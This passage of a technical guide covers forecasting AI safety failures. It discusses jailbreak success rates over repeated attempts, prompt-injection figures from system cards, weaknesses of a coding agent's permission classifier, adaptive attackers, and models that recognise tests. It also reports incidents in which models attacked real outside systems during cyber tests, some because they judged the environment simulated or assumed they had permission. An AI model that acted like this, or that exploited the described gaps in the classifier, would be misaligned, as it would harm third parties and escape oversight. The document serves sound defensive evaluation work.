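Attackers try again when the model refuses. The 10,000 malicious requests already include these retries, so retrying doesn't by itself invalidate the forecast of 400 malicious violations a month. But it does change how many attackers succeed and how much the monthly total varies.

In the earlier case, 100 accounts send all the attacks, 100 each. We assume here that each account has one target, meaning one thing it tries to make the model disclose or do. If every attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an account succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.96^100, or 98%. At the other extreme, attempts on 4% of the targets always succeed and attempts on the rest always fail.

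| | Independent attempts | Every attempt on a target has the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations a month | 400 | 400 |
| Accounts that succeed at least once | 98 | 4 |
| Violations in about 95% of months | 360 to 440 | 100 to 800 |

The expected total is the same because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated.

This only holds if attackers decide in advance how many attempts to make and don't change what they send based on earlier results. If they instead stop once they succeed, then in the all-or-nothing case four accounts would send one request each and the other 96 would send all 100. The model would commit four violations in about 9,600 malicious requests, a failure rate of 0.04% instead of 4%.

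Attackers cause more violations when they reuse prompts that worked. Suppose that each of an account's attempts has an independent 4% chance of success until one succeeds, and that the account then resends that prompt for the rest of its 100 attempts, succeeding half the time. The same 10,000 requests would cause about 3,900 violations. Adaptive attackers, who redesign an attack after seeing the response, could cause even more.

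### How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on the number of attempts and on how much targets differ in difficulty. Feng and colleagues model this with SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), where "best of N" means the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one to work.

If a target has a success probability θ, then N independent attempts on it all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. SABER assumes that θ varies between targets according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, so that its mean is α / (α + β). Averaging (1 − θ)^N over that distribution gives

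P(no success in N attempts) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

P(success within N attempts) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values in Feng and colleagues' own simulations, and the exact formula.

| Attempts on one target | Chance of success, targets differ | Chance of success, every target has the average θ |
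|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |

The last column shows the estimate a developer would get by treating all attempts as independent, each with a 9% chance of success. This estimate is too high because it ignores the difficult targets. After 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded against most of the easy targets, and each attempt on the remaining ones has far less than a 9% chance of success.

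The approximation gives 73% instead of 74% at 100 attempts, which is close enough, but it gives a negative probability at one attempt, so the developer should use the exact formula when N is small.

The parameter α controls how fast success grows with repeated attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves a fraction 10^(−α) of the remaining targets unbroken, which is 40% when α is 0.4 and 71% when it is 0.15. A larger α therefore means faster growth, although Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, which their formula contradicts. The difference in α also explains how random text changes could overtake the other attack method on GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt. In the fitted distributions, the method that led at first has a mean success rate of about 27% and an α of 0.16, while random text changes have a mean of about 15% and an α of 0.37. After 1,000 attempts, the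 early leader had broken 75% of targets and random text changes had broken 93%.

### Fitting the curve from a few attempts

To estimate α and β, the developer makes n attempts on each of K targets and counts the successes k_i on each. The best-fitting values maximise

Σ log B(k_i + α, n − k_i + β) − K × log B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). This fit allows for the fact that a target with no successes in ten attempts may still have a success rate of several percent.

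The version of SABER that usually predicted best starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

P(success within N) ≈ 1 − (1 − P(success within n)) × (n / N)^α

With α = 0.4 and a measured 74% at 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 is 1 − 0.26 × 0.1^0.4, or about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. For each request in each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts and used a random sample of 100 to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.) The baseline underestimates success because it assumes that a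 request will never succeed if all 100 sampled attempts failed.

SABER also underestimated the true rate in nine of the 12 combinations. Its worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is, so a developer should treat SABER's predictions as slightly optimistic.

A Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many targets that almost always or almost never broke. If a filter makes some targets truly impossible to break, the success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues offer a variant that models the share of such targets separately. But a developer can't tell from a hundred failed attempts whether a target is impossible or breaks once in 100,000 tries, so calling it impossible requires a reason other than the test results.

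You can't estimate α from a battery that tries each target once. In the invented example, the 40 failures in 1,000 single attempts determine only the mean, 4%. The three distributions below all have that mean and fit the results equally well.

| α | β | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 4% | 63% |
| 4 | 96 | 4% | 94% |

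Trying many different attacks once each is the best way to measure *a*, but forecasting what persistent attackers will achieve requires several attempts per target. In Feng and colleagues' 10,000-attempt simulation, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 targets. If real attackers would reword a request after each refusal, the repeated attempts in the test should also use new wordings.

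The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker needs about 1,200 attempts for a 90% chance of success and 6,600 for 95%. For three of the real combinations, SABER used 200 attempts per request to predict that attackers would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

### Attempt counts in system cards

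Some developers now publish success rates for more than one attempt in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. The table compares figures from Anthropic's cards with the rates that would result if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
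| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

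In every row, at least one success in several attempts is less likely than independence would imply, as expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. The gap is small at 10 or 15 attempts and large at 100 or 200. A developer who had only the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 and assumed independence would have predicted that fewer than 1% of scenarios would withstand 100 attempts, but 37% did.

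Extrapolating beyond the published number of attempts is risky. The rise from 33.6% to 63% for Opus 4.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.25, which would put success after 1,000 attempts at about 79%. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to only two points, and it assumes the attacker would continue in the same way.

Besides the number of attempts, a reader needs to know the test environment and whether safeguards were on. With safeguards on, the Opus 4.6 figure after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment none of 200 attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, 14 times the rate in the table for the same model. Safeguards reduced the 7.03% rate to 2.09%.

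Comparisons between companies depend on the same details. Schneier on Security gives failure rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark where Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Opus 5 card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule for tests with no failures, that result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

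### Attacks mixed with ordinary requests

Attacks on a deployed service are scattered among ordinary requests, so its operator may want to know the chance of at least one successful attack in the next N requests of all kinds. Feng and colleagues extend SABER to this case. A request is malicious with probability *p*, and a malicious request succeeds with probability θ. Each request therefore causes a violation with probability pθ, and the probability of no violations in N requests is (1 − pθ)^N.

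If all the attacks go after the same target, θ is the same throughout, and averaging over its Beta distribution gives, for large N × p,

P(at least one success) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × (N × p)^(−α)

This is the earlier formula with N replaced by the expected number of attacks, N × p. With α = 0.4, β = 4 and *p* = 0.1%, 100,000 requests contain about 100 attacks, and the chance of at least one success is about 73%.

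If each attack instead goes after a new, randomly chosen target, then every attack has the average success probability, θ = α / (α + β), and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − pθ)^N

Feng and colleagues print this second formula without *p*, as 1 − (1 − θ)^N, which is correct only if every request is malicious. At realistic values, such as 1,000 requests with *p* = 0.1% and θ = 9%, the formula gives 8.7% with *p* and practically 100% without it.

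Both formulas assume that benign requests never cause violations. To include violations from benign requests, the developer can replace pθ with the violation rate *r*. For the invented model, *r* is 0.024%, so the chance of at least one violation of any kind in 1,000 requests is about 21%. Over a month of 10 million requests it is practically 100%, so at that scale the calculation is informative only for much rarer violations.

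### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Suppose the developer is most worried about the model revealing the password to a customer database, and it never did so in the test. The zero-failure bound for 1,000 attacks is 0.3%, or up to 30 such leaks a month, which is too high to be reassuring. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method for this situation. A query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in a thousand tries. Instead of recording only a pass or a fail, the method uses each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which shows how close the query came to causing a failure.

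They call it the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query.
2. Convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in a million, for example, would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

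The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues therefore call this the Gumbel-tail method.

On such a line, −log P shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −log P has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor again gives 2.67 for one query in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%. Continuing the same way gives 1.7% for one query in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million. Test results can therefore be used to predict that some queries will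 fail quite often, even if no query in the test came close to failing.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that a model would answer with one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. Then they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with results from sets up to about a thousand times the size. The baseline in the table fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten.

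| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Errors of this size are large in ordinary terms, but the quantities being forecast vary over dozens of orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

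A model can give the same harmful instructions in many wordings, so a fixed sentence poorly represents harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key word. Many, but not all, of the tails were still roughly straight. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

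The method was less useful for choosing which of two models to use to generate attacks on a fixed budget. It picked the better model in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Jones and colleagues also found that the forecasts tended to be too high, and that this error grew the further they extrapolated.

The forecasting method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. An attack battery usually violates the first assumption, so the developer has to apply the class weights before fitting the line. Under the mostly crude traffic mix, the 200 optimised attacks in the invented battery represent 1% of real attacks, so each represents one real attack in 20,000. Treating the highest score among them as a one-in-1,000 event would make the forecast far too high.

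### Why these forecasts miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of error in the Gumbel-tail method, one of which raises the forecast for every model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event. The score's true rarity varies from sample to sample, but it averages about one in 1,800 on the logarithmic scale the method uses to fit its line. The error is smaller for the second-highest score and smaller still for the third, so the fitted line makes high scores look more common than they are, and extending the line increases the error.

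An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as favouring safety. In the later version, Schwarzer and Niekum caution against using it as a safety margin, because its size depends on how many scores the line uses, how far it extends and the shape of the tail. They also show that a different rule for assigning rarities to the top scores removes the average bias, though not the random error, so a developer can correct the bias without new tests.

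The straight-line forecast is too high if the true curve flattens beyond the test data, and too low if it steepens.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of input that causes failures much more often than the rest. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the test scores show no sign of the problem. In the invented example, if one type of attack makes up one in 5,000 malicious requests, a random sample of 1,000 attacks would miss it about four times in five. A month of traffic would include it about twice. If it usually extracts the database password, a forecast based on the other attacks could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

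Schwarzer and Niekum designed their two main experiments to have this problem, so those experiments don't show how common it is. They also tested 11 open models on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real user conversations. For all 11 models, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

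This result covers one narrow behaviour and one dataset. Still, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low about a third of the time on queries that a single model wrote from a single instruction per substance, and real traffic is more varied. The result on real prompts is probably the better guide for a deployed service.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast results on the second from results on the first, and train the model to reduce the error. In the two constructed experiments, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by factors of 14 to 60. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, which a developer may not have. Because it changes the model, the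 developer would have to measure *a* and *b* again.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

The Gumbel-tail method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues show how much a few samples can miss. They sent five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each.

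| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely output | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column and differ by ten percentage points in the second.

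To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the technique behind the weights for attack classes, but apply it to a model's outputs instead of its inputs. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

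The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer to that query. For example, if half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

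The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An estimate becomes unstable if the unsafe version is too different from the original, because a few answers then get very large weights. It will usually be too low if the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. Angell and colleagues reduce both problems by mixing the two models, or by using the unsafe version to generate only the start of an answer.

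The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. With agents, deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test, a concern Schwarzer and Niekum raise about all methods of this type.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without building an unsafe version. They periodically shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* offers a more general framework, though according to Angell and colleagues its experiments concern the readability of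 children's stories, not safety failures.

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues estimated that the probability of harm from one request to Phi-4 was about one in a million, but that it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings.

To forecast violations, the developer therefore has to average the probabilities over many queries that resemble real traffic. If one of 1,000 representative attacks reveals the database password 1% of the time and the others practically never do, the average is one in 100,000. With 10,000 malicious requests a month, the forecast is one leak every ten months. If the sample had left out that attack, the forecast would have been close to zero.

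## When the test result carries over to deployment

A developer who applies failure rates from a test to live traffic relies on five assumptions. The intervals in the forecast don't account for the chance that any of them is wrong. Running more inputs from the same battery narrows the intervals but doesn't make the assumptions more likely to hold.

| Assumption | The forecast is too low if | The forecast is too high if |
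|---|---|---|
| The tested system is the deployed one | users have more tools, looser permissions or fewer safeguards | the test left out safeguards that users have |
| Within each class, test inputs resemble real ones | the system handles real inputs worse | the system handles real inputs better |
| Attackers don't adapt | attackers develop attacks against this model | defenders adapt faster than attackers |
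| The model behaves the same when tested | it behaves better when it recognises a test | it takes more risks because nothing seems real |
| The same violation rule applies to both | the rule in the test is narrower | the rule in the test is broader |

Much of the evidence concerns one safeguard, the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and published measurements range from 5.7% to 81%.

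### The tested system and the deployed one

The test should use the same prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and version that users get. If the system has several parts, the test should cover them together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the user's project, without review. Giving the classifier a list of dangerous actions therefore measures how well it catches them, but not how often dangerous actions get past the whole permission system.

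Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the whole system on a set of difficult tasks. Of 253 actions that changed something, the classifier reviewed 160, and the other 93 were edits inside the project. Auto mode missed 81% of all the dangerous actions and 70.3% of the dangerous ones that the classifier reviewed. If u is the share of dangerous actions that skipped review, and all of those count as missed, then

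81% = u + (1 − u) × 70.3%

which gives a u of about 36%. Even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of the dangerous actions in this test. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks that involved clearing up leftover files. Agents that couldn't find the usual command-line tool edited the files directly, which skipped the review.

Users also change the system's configuration. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A single failure rate doesn't describe all these configurations, but the developer can measure the rate for each common one and weight it by that configuration's share of use, as with attack classes.

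People who approve actions are part of the system. Auto mode returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A test in which an alert colleague answers the prompts would therefore make the system look safer than it is. The study's own rates may not carry over to deployment either, because the testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than they are at work.

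The developer can check that the two systems match by sending the same harmless requests through the test set-up and the live product, then comparing the logged system prompts, tools and filter decisions. The developer also needs to run the test again for each new version. In its comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's equivalent, Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

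Rerunning the same attacks on a new version can give clearer evidence of a change than testing each version on a separate sample. Suppose the developer updates the invented model and its failures on the 1,000 attacks rise from 40 to 50. With separate samples, chance could easily produce that difference. Because both versions faced the same attacks, the developer can look at which results changed. Suppose 15 attacks newly succeed and five no longer do. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the update made the model worse.

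### Whether test inputs resemble real ones

Reweighting corrects the mix of classes, but each class's failure rate in testing still has to match its rate on real inputs. Auto mode's miss rate, for example, varies greatly depending on which dangerous actions testers choose.

| Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Anthropic |
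| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after hardening | 7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before hardening | 12% | Anthropic |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

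Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the inputs may not explain every difference. But the 5.7% and the 17% both come from its first published evaluation and are for the same version of the classifier. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

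A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52, which gives an exact 95% interval of 8% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic attempts, the interval is about 4% to 7%. The interval for the 52 is approximate because Anthropic publishes only percentages. These may be averages over several runs, since the 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage isn't a whole number of misses out of 52. If the true miss rate on overeager actions were 5.7%, nine or more misses in 52 would occur about one time in 400, so a few dozen real cases were enough to show that the synthetic rate didn't apply to them.

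The likely reason is that the two kinds of action require different judgments. Sending passwords to an unknown address is dangerous whatever the user said, but whether an agent may delete a branch of a code project depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A generator of synthetic attacks produces few such cases unless someone designs them.

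The 17% could be too low for real traffic. The 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, and less obvious ones may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide which parts of a session the classifier should read, so a fresh set of real cases would give a fairer figure.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, writing 128 requests for four kinds of DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems). Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which systems it covers, how much damage the work could do or how risky it is. They compared every action with a reference answer about whether the request authorised it. The resulting 81% has an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%, far above Anthropic's 17%.

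The two figures still don't contradict each other, as Ji and colleagues say. One test used only ambiguous requests, and its miss rate includes actions that never reached the classifier. The tests also used different criteria for which actions were dangerous, one based on the researchers' reference answers and the other on employees' refusals and later flags. The 17%, which Ji and colleagues describe as a rate on production traffic, comes from 52 selected actions, so neither test measured how the classifier performs on a random sample of dangerous actions.

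The classifier has a serious weakness on the ambiguous tasks. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions were practically useless for telling the two apart. In a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it had blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. A developer whose users often give vague instructions should estimate a separate miss rate for tasks with such instructions.

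The Apollo Research pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using three sets that covered broad failures, data theft and threats related to safety. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Besides roughly halving its misses on the hidden attacks, the stronger classifier now missed about 2% of those it had caught before. If its miss rate on the hidden attacks also started at 12%, the new rate would be

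12% × 0.5 + 88% × 2% = 7.8%

or slightly worse than the published 7%, which includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. That doesn't make the 7% a cautious estimate. Blatant attacks can be easier to recognise than well-meant mistakes, and the real overeager actions had the higher miss rate.

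Before release, the developer can check whether the test suite resembles real use by mixing its inputs with real ones from an earlier product and asking people to tell them apart. If they can, the features they relied on are candidates for new attack classes. The failure rates may still be the same, because the inputs could differ in ways that don't affect the model's behavior. A more direct check is to collect a few dozen real cases per attack class, as Anthropic did, and compare the failure rates on real and test inputs.

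### From a miss rate to a violation rate

None of the percentages in the table is a violation rate, because each one starts from actions already known to be dangerous. To estimate how many dangerous actions get through, the developer also needs d, the share of all actions that are dangerous attempts:

missed dangerous actions per action = d × miss rate

A 17% miss rate means 170 missed dangerous actions per million actions if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and fewer than two if one in 100,000 is. A product with an 81% miss rate and very few dangerous attempts could have fewer violations than one with a 5.7% miss rate and many attempts.

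The number of blocked actions isn't enough to estimate d. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the first evaluation, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure could therefore occur without any dangerous attempts. To find out how many attempts were dangerous, someone has to read a sample of both the blocked and the allowed actions.

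In the invented example, suppose the developer tested the model without such a classifier and now adds one. Suppose also that each of the 2,398 forecast violations is a single action that the classifier would review. If the classifier missed 17% of the 1,998 benign violations and 5.7% of the 400 malicious ones, about 363 violations a month would remain. A developer who applied the synthetic 5.7% miss rate to all the violations would forecast 137, and one who applied the 81% rate from the ambiguous tasks would forecast 1,942. The developer therefore needs a separate miss rate for each source of violations, and the rate for benign violations affects this forecast most.

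### Attackers who adapt

Forecasting from a fixed set of tests assumes that attackers keep sending the same kinds of attack however the model responds. If they learn from its responses, the forecast failure rate is usually too low.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gave an early demonstration. It describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had to complete an ordinary task while reading material that contained malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and measured the attacks on other tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three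 simulated workplaces that the teams hadn't designed them for.

The model is long out of date, so the 81% isn't a forecast for current models. The comparison is still useful because both rates came from the same model, and the attacks differed in whether they had been made for it. The 11% failure rate on existing attacks didn't indicate how often a few skilled people could make the model fail.

Newer models resist attacks better, but not completely. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed let participants revise their attacks after seeing the models' responses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts worked. That figure can't be compared directly with the 81%, because it includes every failed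 attempt, while the 81% describes one finished attack. A forecast needs both kinds of number, because attackers fail many times while developing an attack and succeed many times once they have one that works.

One way to include adaptation is to treat finished attacks as a class of their own. If 1% of the 10,000 malicious requests in the example were attacks developed against this model, with a success rate of 81%, the malicious failure rate would rise from 4% to

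0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 81% = 4.8%

and malicious violations from 400 to 477 a month. If 10% were, there would be 1,170. The developer can't know this share before launch, so it is better to report several scenarios than to pick one.

To measure the success rate for this class, the developer can give a skilled team the final system and a fixed budget of time and attempts. The team should develop its attacks on one set of tasks, and someone else should measure their success rate on another. The report should state the budget, since a larger one would probably produce a higher rate. Attacks optimised against an older model don't measure this rate, so the zero successes in 720 attempts on auto mode are limited evidence about it. The measurement also becomes outdated, because attackers keep working after release. Defenders adapt too, and if they improve a filter or ban accounts faster than attackers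 find new methods, the forecast will be too high.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It biases the failure rate only if the model then behaves differently, and the bias can go in either direction. A model might follow its rules more carefully because someone is checking, or take a harmful action because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

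According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

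Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues used different transcripts and questions from the original ones, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 may not reflect better models. They found that every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models to be real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations, so the measurement partly reflects writing style.

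These experiments asked the models directly whether they were being tested. This can overstate awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question in the middle of a task. Counting unprompted mentions of being tested can understate it, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it. The two methods give rough upper and lower limits on awareness, but neither measures how awareness affects violations.

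Real incidents provide more direct evidence of an effect. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. The researchers reran the model many times from that point, changing the information it was shown.

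| Change | Runs in which the model backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the internet is real | 100% |

For this model, a test that looked fake would have overstated how often it attacks systems it knows are real. Anthropic found something similar when it recreated one incident in simulation. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic says its automated tester tried to provoke such actions, and it doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in deployment.

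A developer can't simply discount failures in which the model says it is in a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said so while it was attacking real systems. When researchers gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently because it assumed it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real had no effect, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model engaged the target from about 69% to 23%. The features of a test that distort its result therefore vary from model to model.

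A short calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let g be the share of attacks in the battery that the model recognises as tests. Then

measured *a* = g × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − g) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the invented model recognises 80% of the attacks as tests and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate of 4% then means that it fails on 20% of the remaining attacks. If real attacks never look like tests, the forecast should be 2,000 malicious violations a month instead of 400. If all 40 failures came from attacks that the model had taken to be unreal, the real number could be close to zero. The AUROC can't be used as g because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts when asked, not how often it notices a test unprompted.

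To check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the developer can take a sample of attacks, add or remove signs that the setting is artificial, and compare the failure rates on the original and edited versions. If the rates hardly change, test awareness is probably not distorting the forecast much, although the edits may have left in a sign that nobody thought of.

### Making tests more realistic

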